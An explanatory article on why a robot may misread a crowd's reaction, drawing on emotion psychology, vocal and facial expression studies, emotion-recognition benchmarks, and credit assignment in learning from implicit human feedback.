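# Why a robot can misread a crowd's reaction: inferring human judgments from social signals

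## A crowd gasps at a robot: what the robot would have to work out

People scowl at a robot vacuum cleaner, tell off an automatic door, or laugh at a delivery robot stuck on a kerb. These reactions are *social signals*, meaning facial expressions, sounds, gestures, postures or remarks that carry information about a person's state or attitude. A robot with a camera and a microphone can record them, and they require no extra effort from the people who produce them. In *Using Social Cues to Recognize Task Failures for HRI* (human-robot interaction), Bremers, Pabst and colleagues (2023) review attempts to use these signals to help robots notice their own mistakes. They see the main opportunity in errors that the robot's software misses but people nearby notice.

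A recorded reaction helps only if the robot can work out what people were reacting to and whether they liked it. An invented scene shows how much the robot would have to infer.

A one-armed delivery robot is crossing a station concourse. A suitcase slides off a loaded trolley and falls towards a small child. The robot swings its arm out, passing close to the child's head, and catches the suitcase in its gripper. The crowd gasps.

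The crowd may have gasped out of relief that the suitcase missed the child or admiration for the catch, which would be approval. Perhaps they disapproved, alarmed by a metal arm moving fast within a hand's breadth of a child's face. Or perhaps hardly anyone was watching the robot, and people gasped because the departure board had just shown that the last train was cancelled.

The robot's next move depends on why the crowd gasped. If people were relieved, it should put the suitcase down and stop the next falling one the same way. If the arm alarmed them, it should hold the arm still or draw it back slowly, and in future look for another way to stop a suitcase, such as using a wider sweep or blocking it with its body. Concluding that the crowd wanted the suitcase to fall would be one of the worst mistakes it could make. If people were reacting to the departure board, the robot should change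 nothing, because it has learned nothing about its arm. A robot that mistakes alarm for approval will swing its arm past more children, while one that mistakes relief for alarm may fail to stop the next suitcase.

A human bystander would usually know within a second or two why the crowd gasped. She knows that suitcases are heavy, small children are fragile and robot arms are hard. She saw which way people were facing, and she sees what happens next: somebody claps, or a father pulls the child away and glares at the machine, or the whole hall looks up at the board. Clore and Ortony (2013), in *Psychological Construction in the OCC Model of Emotion*, hold that situations distinguish emotions better than patterns of bodily response. The bystander's method fits that view, since she reads the situation and treats the gasp as one more clue.

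A bystander hardly needs the gasp. Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2023) point out in *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* that observers can predict what people will feel from a sparse description of an event. Someone told only that a machine caught a suitcase just above a toddler's head can make a fair guess at how the parents feel. Ong, Zaki and Goodman (2018) propose in their review, *Computational Models of Emotion Inference in Theory of Mind*, that a bystander who has both the situation and the expression can combine them, giving more weight to whichever is more reliable in that context.

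They also explain why the bystander is usually but not always right. She may attend to features of the event that the people involved do not care about, for instance because her culture has different norms. Or she may be wrong about what they knew and wanted. For example, if she thinks everyone saw the suitcase, she will misjudge the man who saw only the arm.

### From the suitcase to the recording

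Several steps lie between the falling suitcase and the file on the robot's disk:

event → what people saw and believed → appraisal → expression → sensor data

Ong and colleagues describe most of this chain, from the outcome of an event, through a person's beliefs and desires, to an emotion and its outward signs. The final step is the robot's recording of those signs.

Some people in a crowd see only part of an event. Suppose a man stands behind a pillar that hides the trolley. He sees an arm shoot out towards a child and concludes that the robot has malfunctioned. His gasp may be as loud as that of the woman beside him, who saw everything, but he is reacting to a malfunction that didn't happen, so the robot shouldn't count his gasp as a judgment of the catch.

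*Appraisal* is a person's assessment of an event against what they wanted and expected, which gives rise to an emotion. Houlihan and colleagues write that a person typically considers whether she got what she wanted, who caused the event and with what intention, whether she could influence it, and how likely it was. The child in the concourse is safe, as everyone wanted, but nobody expected a machine to bring that about. Much of the gasp may come from surprise, which alone does not reveal whether people were pleased. In *The Cognitive Structure of Emotions*, Ortony, Clore and Collins (2022) allow for surprise that is pleasant, unpleasant or neither.

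A gasp is decent evidence of *arousal*, which is how activated or calm a person is, whether the feeling is good or bad. *Path Models of Vocal Emotion Communication* (Bänziger, Hosoya and Scherer, 2015) describes arousal as a scale from intense activation down to calmness or even sleep. The robot needs to work out the *valence*, which is how positive or negative a feeling or expression is, but intense reactions to good and bad events can look much alike.

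Next, the robot would have to interpret each person's expression. One commuter gasps, another freezes, and a third shows nothing because she is on the phone. The meaning of even a clear expression depends on the context. Scarantino (2017), in *How to Do Things with Emotional Expressions*, gives the example of a man baring his teeth, who is straining if he is lifting a heavy weight at the gym but angry if he is facing a driver who took his parking space. Some facial movements express no emotion. Bremers and colleagues mention sneezes, yawns and the eye's adjustment to light.

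Finally, the expression has to reach the sensors. Bänziger and colleagues separate the measurable features of a voice from a listener's impression of them, because transmission often adds noise and the listener's senses then process the result. Their listener is human, but the same problem arises with a microphone in a station, which picks up echoes, loudspeaker announcements and the robot's own motors along with the crowd. The camera may have been pointing at the suitcase instead of the crowd. If the robot's software then labels the sound "gasp, loud", that label is already a guess.

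The recording is the robot's only evidence of what went on in the crowd. The robot's log of its own arm movements helps, but it doesn't record who saw the arm or what they thought of it. So the robot has to reason backwards from the recording to an expression, from the expression to an appraisal, and from the appraisal to what people believed and wanted. People do this all the time. Ong and colleagues use the term *reverse appraisal* for inferring someone's beliefs and desires from an event and an emotion. *How Psychological Stress Affects Emotional Prosody* draws on a similar model by the psychologists Patrik Juslin and Klaus Scherer, in which a listener uses vocal cues, which are never foolproof, to infer both the speaker's emotion and their assessment of the situation.

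To reason backwards from a reaction to its causes, a robot needs a *reaction model*, an assumption about which reactions people show, given what they want, believe and see. A programmer may write this model down explicitly or build it in without noticing, for example by scoring a smile as plus one.

Bremers and colleagues recommend treating social cues as a signal that correlates with failure, without trying to derive intrinsic meaning from them, since so much besides the robot's failure can influence them. This is sensible advice for detecting possible trouble. If gasps often accompany trouble, a robot that hears one should pause and check. The advice is less helpful with the suitcase, because people gasp at near misses, rescues and cancelled trains, and a correlation averaged over all three doesn't show whether the robot should repeat the catch. To decide that, the robot needs to know what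 caused the gasp.

### What people felt, how they judged the action, what they want done

Even once the robot has established that the crowd was reacting to the catch, it could be trying to infer what people felt, how they judged the action, or what they want the robot to do in future. People can easily feel alarmed by an action they approve of, or approve of an action without wanting the robot to repeat it.

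The difference between feeling and judgement is clearest in the OCC model, named after Ortony, Clore and Collins, which sorts emotions by what they respond to. *Start Your EM(otion En)gine* (2023) explains that people find events desirable or undesirable according to their goals, agents' actions praiseworthy or blameworthy according to their standards, and objects appealing or unappealing according to their tastes. Relief and fear are responses to events, and neither is defined by what anyone thought of the robot. *Emotional Interaction between Artificial Companion Agents and the Elderly* (2016) defines relief as being pleased that an undesirable prospect did not come about, and fear as being displeased at such a prospect.

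So a commuter can be glad that the child is unhurt and still think the swing of the arm was reckless. The child's father may be visibly terrified, yet think the robot did very well. A robot that learned from the valence of his expression would treat his fear as disapproval and learn to leave suitcases alone.

The model classifies emotions by their structure and, according to the same 2023 summary, offers no theory of how people express them. It defines relief, but the robot would need another source to learn how often relieved people gasp.

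An emotion word is not much use to the robot either if the robot doesn't know what the emotion is about. Ong and colleagues contrast a man who is angry, a man who is angry at a bad outcome, and a man who is angry at the unfair process behind it. "Angry" describes all three, but we would expect each to behave differently. Similarly, alarm at the suitcase and alarm at the arm may sound identical but call for opposite changes to the robot's behaviour.

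The robot would also have to work out what people want done, and emotional expressions can carry some of that information. Scarantino argues that an emotional expression can serve four communicative functions: expressing the emotion, representing how things are in the world, trying to get someone else to do something, and committing the person to a course of action. He draws on a list by the psychologist Paul Ekman, in which a person's angry face carries information about what provoked her, what she is likely to do next, and her wish that the offender stop. A shriek as the arm swings towards the child might well mean "stop". A gasp after the suitcase is safely in the gripper conveys no particular request. Even a clear "stop" applies to this arm at this moment and does not settle what the robot should do next month with a different suitcase and no child nearby.

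### From a reaction to a rule for next time

The gasp is *implicit feedback*, a reaction that contains information about how well an agent did, though the person did not mean to teach it. *Explicit feedback* is a rating, comparison, correction or instruction that a person gives to guide the agent, such as shouting "Keep that arm away from her!" at the robot or pressing a thumbs-down on its screen. Although Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, expect implicit feedback to be less informative over a given stretch of time and perhaps harder to interpret, it has the advantage that people give it anyway.

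The border between explicit and implicit feedback is not fixed. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) reports that users of systems that recommend videos and posts now deliberately adjust behaviour that designers once took to be natural, in order to steer what they see. Station regulars who learn that the robots adapt to gasps could likewise gasp on purpose, and Cui and colleagues warn that such manipulation could do harm when a robot works among other people. Recommender research also tends to treat implicit feedback as positive. That may be fair for clicks, which can show interest, but a robot built on the same assumption could mistake a gasp for approval.

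To act on the crowd's wishes, the robot needs them in a form it can use to choose between actions. The standard form is a *reward function*, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome to represent what a person wants or what an agent is trained to seek. If r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive moments, the agent tries to maximize the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) gives later rewards less weight. *Value learning* means inferring what people want, here in the form of a reward function, from evidence such as their choices, reactions, ratings or answers.

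In Cui and colleagues' formulation, the person has a reward function that the robot cannot observe. The robot observes the person's reactions, and the probability of each reaction depends on that hidden function and on what has happened so far. "What has happened" includes anything in the surroundings or in the person that affects the reaction, so the departure board is part of it. Cui and colleagues assume that the reward function stays fixed over time, while the reactions can change as the person's picture of the task and of the robot changes. That assumption is reasonable for the concourse, but it means that a change in reaction need not reflect a change in what people want. By the tenth time the arm catches a suitcase in mid-air, the regulars may not gasp at all because they have come to expect the catch, even though they want the same things as before.

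 By the tenth such rescue, that is, the station's regulars may stay silent, with exactly the same wishes as before.

Suppose one reward function gives −100 if the suitcase hits a child, −5 if the arm passes within a hand's breadth of a child, and −1 if the parcel arrives late. A second function is identical, except that it gives 0 for the close pass. If the robot could only catch the suitcase or stand by, catching scores higher under both functions (−5 or 0, against −100). But suppose that next time the robot could also roll into the suitcase's path, which protects the child just as well but delays the parcel. Rolling then scores higher under the first function (−1 against −5), and catching scores higher under the second (0 against −1). To choose correctly, the robot has to know how much people minded the close pass compared with an alternative that nobody in the concourse saw.

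## What the sound and sight of a reaction reveal

The robot's choice between catching the next suitcase and rolling into its path should depend on how much people minded the arm. Its first clue is a sound that may last less than a second. Experiments suggest that people can usually hear how strong a feeling is, but often not whether it is pleasant. Software has much of the same difficulty because it typically learns from labels that people supply.

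### Why a loud gasp is hard to read

For *Do nonlinear vocal phenomena signal negative valence or high emotion intensity?*, Anikin, Pisanski and Reby (2020) needed sounds that could express either a pleasant or an unpleasant emotion. They started with real-life recordings of people gasping, moaning, roaring and screaming. Listeners had previously rated 61 of these sounds highly for both kinds of emotion. After a pilot study, the researchers dropped 13 that did not fit both well enough and used a voice synthesizer to copy the remaining 48, including seven gasps of fright or surprise.

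Nine hundred people took part online, 300 in each of three experiments. In the first, participants heard the sounds with no context and rated either how the person felt or how intense the emotion was. In the second, a short story and pictures made the situation pleasant or unpleasant, and participants rated how the person felt. In the third, participants also had a context, but they rated how intensely the person was feeling a named emotion.

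Context mattered most for screams. On a scale from 0 (terrible) to 100 (great), listeners rated screams 75.1 on average if the person had supposedly won the lottery and 26.6 if a ghost was supposedly chasing them. The gap between pleasant and unpleasant contexts was 48.4 points for screams, 33.8 for roars, 29.7 for moans and 17.9 for gasps. The figure for gasps is rough because it is based on only seven of them. Under the statistical model, there is a 95% chance that the true gap is between 10.8 and 24.8 points (the 95% credible interval). Context had no detectable effect on how intense the gasps seemed.

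People's judgments of gasps changed least, which is a little surprising. Listeners found gasps the least intense of the four sounds, so perhaps there was less feeling to reinterpret, but the experiment did not test that explanation. It also does not show how many gasps in a station would be ambiguous, because Anikin and colleagues deliberately chose ambiguous sounds.

They also made harsher versions of each sound by adding chaos, a rapid and irregular fluctuation in the pitch of the voice. This made the sounds seem 15.0 points more unpleasant when listeners had no context, but only 6.8 points more in an unpleasant context and 5.4 in a pleasant one. Listeners seem to have relied on the roughness of the voice mainly when they had little other information.

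People make harsh sounds when they are delighted as well as when they are distressed, so Anikin and colleagues suggest that the link between harshness and unpleasant feeling may be a bias in listeners rather than a fact about voices. A robot whose software was trained on these listeners' ratings would learn the bias too, and might classify a crowd's harsh cheers as distress.

Holz, Larrouy-Maestri and Poeppel (2021), in *The paradoxical role of emotional intensity in the perception of vocal affect*, found that stronger feelings are easier to recognize, but only up to a point. They recorded ten women, none of them professional actors, expressing achievement, positive surprise, sexual pleasure, anger, fear and pain at four levels of intensity. Ninety German speakers then judged the 480 sounds in three experiments with 30 listeners each.

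| Intensity of the emotion | Average arousal rating (1 to 7) | Listeners named the right emotion | Listeners got the valence right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3.63 | 49.3% | 72.6% |
| Moderate | 4.33 | 54.2% | 73.8% |
| Strong | 5.13 | 57.8% | 76.4% |
| Peak | 5.79 | 43.1% | 68.5% |

The last two columns come from listeners who chose one of the six emotions or "none of these". "Right" means their choice matched what the speaker was trying to express. Guessing would be right about 17% of the time for emotion and 50% for valence.

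Arousal ratings rose with each step in intensity, while accuracy on emotion and valence rose and then fell at the peak. Listeners did worst on valence when the emotion was pleasant and at peak intensity, getting 53.7% of those sounds right, barely better than chance. Surprise became harder to recognize at the peak, but fear stayed about the same and achievement became easier.

Holz and colleagues' speakers were performing, and real cries might be clearer. Atias, Todorov and colleagues (2019), in *Loud and unclear*, tested this with sounds from intense real events, such as joyful reunions and frightening encounters. Listeners confused the pleasant sounds with the unpleasant ones, and the confusion grew with intensity. In recordings of real lottery winners, the larger the prize, the more negative the winners sounded to listeners. Seeing the situation could switch listeners' judgments of the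 same sounds from positive to negative, or the reverse.

A very loud gasp is good evidence that something important happened, but not that it was bad. Quieter reactions may be easier to classify as positive or negative, since listeners judged strong but not extreme sounds correctly about three times in four. Even at that accuracy, a robot that changed its behaviour after every gasp would make many errors.

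### Faces, bodies and frustrated smiles

Intense faces can be as ambiguous as intense voices, so adding a camera may not solve the problem. In *Body Cues, Not Facial Expressions, Discriminate Between Intense Positive and Negative Emotions*, Aviezer, Trope and Todorov (2012) showed people photographs of tennis players who had just won or lost an important point. Viewers who saw the body, with or without the face, could reliably tell winners from losers, but those who saw only the face could not. When the researchers put a winner's face on a loser's body, viewers tended to read the face as unhappy.

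A robot that crops its video to faces may therefore discard the most useful part of the picture. In the concourse, it would learn little from a row of open mouths but could learn more from seeing people throw up their arms in celebration or step back from the machine.

The faces may have held information that the viewers missed. Holz and colleagues point to later work on intense expressions, which found that facial movements contained clues to valence that viewers failed to use. They suggest the same may be true of voices. If so, software could in principle do better than people.

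In *Exploring Temporal Patterns in Classifying Frustrated and Delighted Smiles*, Hoque, McDuff and Picard (2012) asked people to act frustrated, and also frustrated them for real with an online form that lost what they had typed. People seldom smiled when acting, but most of them smiled when the form failed. Software that tracked how each smile developed over time told frustrated smiles from delighted ones better than human judges did. A system that scored every smile as approval would have misread the people whose form failed, and one trained only on acted frustration would have had few examples of frustrated people smiling.

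### Do expressions reveal feelings or influence people?

Psychologists disagree about how to explain such results. Some hold that an emotion produces the sound or facial movement, so an observer can infer the emotion from the expression. Others draw on research into animal communication and see expressions as ways of influencing others. On this view, a scream may summon help or scare off an attacker, and what it conveys depends on the situation.

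The peak-intensity results are hard to explain on the read-out view. If each feeling produces its own distinctive expression, a stronger feeling should produce an expression that is easier to identify. Atias and colleagues found the reverse and concluded that their results fit the social-influence view better.

Holz and colleagues suggest that a very intense sound may work mainly as an alarm that makes others pay attention at once, while they find out from their surroundings whether the news is good or bad. Such a sound could reliably indicate arousal but carry little information about valence. This would explain most of the listening results, so the ambiguity of screams alone does not show that people scream to influence others.

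Researchers also disagree about how specific facial expressions are to particular emotions. Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) reviewed the research on faces in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*. They accept that people scowl more often than chance when angry. But angry people often do not scowl, and people scowl for other reasons, such as concentration. An observer therefore cannot safely conclude from a scowl that a person is angry.

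Alan Cowen, Dacher Keltner and colleagues are more optimistic, particularly about short wordless sounds such as laughs, sighs and gasps, which they call vocal bursts. In *Mapping 24 Emotions Conveyed by Brief Human Vocalization* (2019), they report that listeners can distinguish at least 24 kinds of emotion in these bursts. They have also found that people in different cultures recognize many of the same ones.

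The two sides rely on partly different evidence. Much of the research on recognition uses posed expressions, which people produce on request, so researchers know which emotion each person meant to convey. But someone asked to sound afraid will try to be understood, and may produce a clearer sound than a frightened person would. Success at recognizing posed expressions shows that people share conventions for conveying an emotion, but not how often they follow those conventions when something frightens them.

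Spontaneous recordings avoid that problem, but researchers then know what happened to the person and have to infer what the person felt. They can reasonably treat a lottery win as a happy event, but the winner may also feel shock or disbelief, and a large prize may well produce more of both. So when listeners rate a big winner's cry as negative, they may be misreading joy or correctly hearing another feeling mixed in with it.

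Holz and colleagues' results partly support both sides. German-speaking listeners correctly named the emotions in recordings made in Boston far more often than chance would predict, even at peak intensity, but they were wrong on more than half of the peak sounds. Comparing Boston and Frankfurt is also a weak test of whether recognition is universal.

Even if Cowen and Keltner are right and people everywhere would recognize the gasp as surprise, the robot would still not know whether the surprise was welcome.

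### From recording to label

Emotion-recognition software starts with a recording, made by a microphone that measures air pressure thousands of times a second. The software cuts these measurements into short overlapping windows, each a few hundredths of a second long, and calculates how much energy each window contains at different frequencies. Side by side, the results form a *spectrogram*, a picture of the sound with time running across and frequency running upwards. A gasp appears as a brief smear of noise, perhaps with a few bands where the voice sounded.

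With video, the software first looks for faces and marks points on them, such as the corners of the mouth. It may then estimate *action units*, which are numbered facial movements from a coding system that psychologists developed. Unit 12 pulls up the corners of the lips, unit 4 lowers the brows and unit 26 drops the jaw. An action unit describes a movement without naming an emotion, so a report of "unit 26, strong" is still fairly close to what the camera recorded. Many newer systems skip action units and use a neural network that learns its own features from examples. These features are long lists of numbers that have no agreed meaning.

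Designers decide at this stage what the software can detect. *Mind the Motions* (Lee, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) presents Motion2Mind, a test of body language built from four-second clips with eight images per second. The average gasp in Anikin and colleagues' experiment lasted 0.88 seconds, so it would span about seven images. The test's automatic voice labels cover speaking rate, pitch and long pauses. These suit conversation, but speaking rate doesn't apply to a crowd's gasp.

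A classifier then turns the features into a score for each label on a fixed list. A common way to convert scores into probabilities is the softmax function. If zₖ is the score for label k, its probability is

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where the sum runs over every label on the list. Suppose the labels are "alarm", "relief" and "neutral", and the gasp gets scores of 2.0, 1.5 and 0. The probabilities are then about 57%, 35% and 8%.

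If the robot stores only the top label, it records "alarm" and loses the 35% chance of relief. Storing all three probabilities is better, but they add up to 100% only because the designer limited the software to those three labels. If people were reacting to the departure board, the software would still divide 100% of the probability among alarm, relief and neutral.

### What accuracy on labelled clips measures

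The same method can be applied to whole crowds. In an early example, *Emotional Sounds of Crowds*, Franzoni, Biondi and Milani (2020) cut recordings from large events into pieces of equal length, turned each piece into a spectrogram and trained a neural network to sort these images. The network had already learned to pick out shapes and textures from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, so it needed fewer crowd recordings. The researchers reported promising results.

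A classifier can plausibly infer a crowd's judgment from sound, because booing and cheering sound different and usually mean different things. But even if it matched the labels on 95% of its test clips, the robot would still need information about where those labels came from.

A clip's label may describe the event more than the sound if the person labelling it knew what had happened. Someone who only listened can record only their own impression, including any bias against harsh voices. In both cases, nobody has asked the people in the crowd what they meant. Listeners also agree less when they have only the sound. In Anikin and colleagues' experiments, an individual's valence ratings had a correlation of 0.65 with the group average when everyone knew the context, and 0.50 when nobody did.

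A classifier can also succeed for the wrong reason. If most approving clips come from football stadiums and most disapproving ones from street protests, it could score well by detecting the echo of a stadium. It would probably do worse in a station, where cheers and boos have the same echo.

Even a classifier that responds to the right features can mislead if the mix of reactions changes. Suppose it correctly identifies 80% of alarmed gasps and 80% of relieved ones, and is tested on equal numbers of each. In that test, 80% of its reports of alarm are right. If it is then used in a station where the robot is good at its job, perhaps only 10 of every 100 gasps express alarm. The classifier will correctly report alarm for 8 of those 10, but it will also report alarm for 18 of the 90 relieved gasps, so only 8 of its 26 reports of alarm, or about 31%, are right. Its accuracy on each kind of gasp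 hasn't changed, but a robot that relied on its reports would give up a useful behaviour because of reactions that were mostly relief.

### How recent models score

Multimodal language models, which take in images and sometimes sound as well as text, are much more flexible than a classifier with three labels. They can use dialogue and surroundings, and they can explain their answers. Researchers have built several *benchmarks*, standard sets of test questions with answer keys, to measure how well these models understand emotion.

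*EmoBench-M* (Hu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) combines 13 tasks. In some, a model must identify the emotion of an actor who is speaking or singing. Others use conversations, or require the model to judge whether a remark is sarcastic or explain why an audience laughed. In a 2026 revision of the paper, Google's Gemini-3.0-Pro had the highest average score, 70.5 out of 100, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with 66.5. Random guessing scored 25.4.

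Hu and colleagues describe even the best scores as well below human performance, but their main comparison does not show how large the gap is, because it compares the models with one another and with guessing. The researchers gave GPT-5.2 images and text but no sound, while Gemini-3.0-Pro also had the audio. GPT-5.2's score therefore shows how well a model can do with faces and words, but does not show how well it would interpret a gasp.

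The test also differs from the concourse because its clips were filtered. Three graduate students reviewed every clip, and Hu and colleagues kept it only if the students' majority label matched the original one. This makes scoring fairer, because a model doesn't lose points over a faulty label, but it also removes many of the clips that people disagree about. A gasp that could mean relief or alarm would probably be removed. Even among the clips that remained, Gemini-3.0-Pro had trouble with surprise.

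The laughter task comes closest to what the robot has to do, because the model must explain what set off a reaction. GPT-5.2 scored 76.2 on it and Gemini-3.0-Pro scored 71.0. But the task has only 80 clips, and another language model graded the answers. Its grades correlated at only 0.40 with those of human judges, so the five-point difference may mean very little.

Lee and colleagues' Motion2Mind test does include human scores. Its 1,022 items come from films, sitcoms and reality shows. Some show a gesture or posture that reveals a state of mind, and others show a noticeable one with no particular psychological meaning. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for two groups of people and for GPT-o1, an OpenAI model that was already old when the paper appeared in November 2025.

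| Task | Experts | Non-experts | GPT-o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether a given cue appears in the clip | 89.0 | 92.0 | 45.0 |
| Explain a cue that has a meaning | 76.3 | 63.3 | 64.9 |
| Recognize that a cue has no particular meaning | 86.3 | 73.3 | 50.6 |
| Predict the next line of dialogue | 90.0 | 83.3 | 95.7 |

The model explained meaningful cues about as well as the non-experts did, but it did worse than they did when a cue had no meaning. In one clip, it interpreted a person simply sitting forward as a sign that they wanted to show empathy. Smaller models over-interpreted even more, and Qwen 2.5-3B did not recognize any of the meaningless cues as meaningless. A robot with this habit would mistake people's yawns and shuffles in the station for judgments about its arm.

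GPT-o1 did best at predicting the next line of dialogue, probably in large part because it received up to a minute of the surrounding dialogue along with the images. It did badly at saying whether someone had smiled or touched their neck, which seems easier. So a model can give a plausible account of a scene while missing what the people in it did.

The human scores also depend on how the correct answers were chosen. Lee and colleagues took the possible meanings of each cue from a single dictionary of body language, and annotators chose the meaning that best fitted the scene. A correct answer therefore matches the annotators' choice. For film and sitcom clips, it cannot show what the person on screen felt, because that person was acting.

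Other benchmarks test whether models connect emotions to the right evidence. *EmotionHallucer* (2025) separates errors about the emotion from errors about the cues used to infer it. A model might correctly decide that a man is afraid but base this on a frown that isn't there. Ordinary accuracy scores would count the answer as correct. But a robot that relied on frowns to detect fear could miss it in a man who wasn't frowning, or wrongly see it in a man frowning at his phone.

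A set of 4,000 questions presented in 2026 tests for such false links. Some questions are about whether an irrelevant sound, such as a foghorn in a clip of a happy person, contributes to the person's emotion. Others are about cues that are missing from the clip, such as a loud gasp that supposedly adds to a person's surprise. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, answered 78.0% of the ordinary questions about sound correctly, but only 63.5% of these trick questions. It scored 57.0% on questions about whether the sound and the picture conveyed the same emotion.

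Training can reduce this kind of error. After a smaller model was trained to prefer answers that relied on cues present in the clip, its score on the trick questions about sound rose from 53.1% to 82.6%. This is a large improvement, but the team that trained the model also designed the test.

Sound and picture may also conflict, as when a laughing voice accompanies a tense face. *AV-EMO-Reasoning* (2025) includes such conflicts to test whether a model follows the sound or the picture. To keep the scoring reliable, it uses only four emotion labels on which people tend to agree: neutral, happy, angry and sad. This leaves out fear and surprise, the emotions people would most readily associate with a gasp.

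A possible remedy is to make models reason about what people believe and intend before naming an emotion. *Unveiling the Cognitive Compass* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 24 existing datasets, arranged in three levels from recognizing emotions to explaining their causes. Even leading models had serious difficulty at the top level. Prompting the models to work through people's mental states step by step improved the results of the stronger commercial systems.

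Lee and colleagues had less success with methods of this type. One of them raised Qwen 2.5-32B's score on meaningless cues from 30.0% to 40.0%, far below the non-experts' 73.3%. It also lowered the model's score for predicting the next line of dialogue from 83.2% to 67.0%.

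## Finding what the reaction was about

Suppose the software correctly labels the gasp as alarm. The robot still has to decide what alarmed people. In the seconds before the gasp, it rolled forward, swung its arm and closed its gripper on a suitcase. Meanwhile, a trolley lost part of its load and the departure board changed.

*Credit assignment* means deciding which earlier event or action a piece of feedback refers to. This is difficult because people may react late, react early when they see trouble coming, or react to something other than the robot, such as a funny message on their phone.

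### Dividing one reaction among several actions

In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) proposed a method that later researchers have kept using. People trained a program by pressing one key for approval and another for disapproval. When the program played Tetris, it placed less than one piece per second, so a trainer could judge each placement separately. But when it drove a simulated car out of a valley, it chose a new action about every 150 milliseconds, too quickly for a trainer to respond to one action before the next began.

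For the car, Knox and Stone assumed that each key press was about a single action, without assuming which one. They described people's reaction times with a probability density f, a curve whose area between any two delays gives the probability that the true delay lies between them. If an action began tᵢ seconds before the feedback and ended tᵢ₋₁ seconds before it, its credit is

cᵢ = ∫ f(x) dx, taken from x = tᵢ₋₁ to x = tᵢ

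An action's credit is the probability that the feedback was about it, given how long ago it happened. The credits of all recent actions add up to 1. Knox and Stone set f to zero for delays under 0.2 seconds because they assumed that nobody can respond faster than that.

Suppose the gasp in the concourse comes 1.2 seconds after the arm starts to swing and 0.5 seconds after the gripper closes. Before the swing, the robot was rolling along. The table divides the credit using three different densities. Knox and Stone used the first for the car and gave the second as an example. The second is a gamma distribution (shape 2.0, scale 0.28), which looks like a lopsided hump, shifted here to start at 0.2 seconds. The third comes from *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017), which applied the method to a video game.

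| Assumed delay | Rolling (4.0 to 1.2 s before the gasp) | Swinging the arm (1.2 to 0.5 s before) | Holding the suitcase (last 0.5 s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything from 0.2 to 0.6 s, equally likely | 0% | 25% | 75% |
| Gamma, starting at 0.2 s | 13% | 58% | 29% |
| Anything from 0.2 to 4 s, equally likely | 74% | 18% | 8% |

In the bottom row, the possible delays cover 3.8 seconds. The swing took up 0.7 seconds of that, so it gets 0.7/3.8, or 18%, of the credit. Rolling gets the most credit in that row only because it lasted longest.

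Each density makes a different action the most likely cause of the same gasp, so the robot's conclusion depends heavily on an assumption about human reaction times. The survey *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) calls the best density unclear and largely unexplored. *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning* (2024), a study of whether programs can learn from a trainer's tone of voice, still used the gamma density.

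Researchers also apply the credits in different ways. Suppose the gasp counts as −1. The prosody study multiplies the feedback by the credit, so with the gamma density the swing would receive −0.58 and the rolling −0.13. Warnell and colleagues keep −1 as the target for every action and use the credit to weight the squared error, w(Ĥ − h)², where w is the credit, Ĥ is the program's prediction of the feedback and h is the actual feedback. With the same gamma credits, this method would lower the prediction for all three actions, most strongly for the swing.

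With either method, the program can recover from dividing a single gasp wrongly among its actions. If people usually gasp when the arm swings and rarely when the robot just rolls, the program will gradually learn to predict different reactions to the two actions. Ignoring delays can make feedback less useful. In a maze test in *DQN-TAMER* (2018), when feedback was immediate, adding it directly to a program's reward helped the program learn, but this advantage disappeared when the feedback came late.

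Knox and Stone's method suits a trainer at a keyboard better than a crowd in a station. It divides all the credit for a reaction among the robot's actions, so if people gasped at something on the departure board, it would still attribute the gasp to the rolling, the swing and the catch. It also doesn't allow for reactions that come before their cause. A bystander who sees the arm start to wobble may wince before it hits anything, and the formula would attribute her wince to whatever the robot did earlier.

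### Reactions to a coffee robot

People in everyday settings can also react much later than any of these densities allow. Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Signal or 'Noise'*, put a coffee-making robot in a university hallway for about three weeks. People ordered on a touchscreen, and the robot's arm loaded a capsule and a cup into a coffee machine, pressed the button and delivered the drink. No experimenter stood by, so people could watch, chat, look at their phones or walk away.

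The researchers programmed the robot to make occasional errors, such as leaving out the capsule or failing to pick up the full cup, and then to correct them. The robot also made unplanned errors, which it did not correct automatically. The researchers recorded 49 people in 39 interactions, 26 with one person and 13 with groups of two to seven. The robot made 43 errors across 25 of the interactions.

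People reacted to 42 of the 43 errors. Two coders timed each reaction from the first moment the person could have noticed the error. The average delay was 18.81 seconds, with a standard deviation of 36.56 seconds. That wide spread suggests that a few very long delays pulled up the average, so the typical delay was probably shorter. Still, the average is more than four times the longest delay that Warnell and colleagues allowed. Their formula would give no credit to the real cause of a reaction that late.

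The delay before people reacted includes the time they took to notice the error. Someone reading a message may not see the arm fail to pick up a capsule, and may realize only when the machine pours hot water. If the robot considered the last minute of its behaviour to allow for such delays, it would have to pick the cause of the reaction from many more actions.

One error could also cause several reactions. In one case, the robot dropped a capsule on the floor, went through the motions of loading it, closed the machine and brewed plain water. The person first said "Oh no", and later remarked that no coffee would brew without a capsule. The robot did not immediately recover from 22 of the errors, and people reacted again to the consequences of 14 of them. If the robot attributed each reaction to the action it had just taken, it might learn that people dislike it closing the lid.

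People nearly always react to errors, but to estimate how often a reaction means there has been an error, the robot also needs to know how they behave when nothing has gone wrong. Stiber and colleagues counted the same signals in both situations.

| Signal | Share of the 43 errors | Share of the 39 interactions, outside errors |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 60% | 62% |
| Laughing | 35% | 33% |
| Leaning in | 47% | 41% |
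| Looking away | 23% | 56% |
| Shocked expression | 23% | 3% |
| Grimacing | 21% | 0% |
| Freezing | 14% | 0% |
| Physically helping the robot | 44% | 0% |

Smiles were common both with and without errors, but shocked expressions and grimaces were rare or absent when there was no error, so they look much more useful. The rate of shocked expressions was about eight times as high with errors (23%) as without (3%), but this may not mean that a shocked face is eight times as likely whenever there has been an error.

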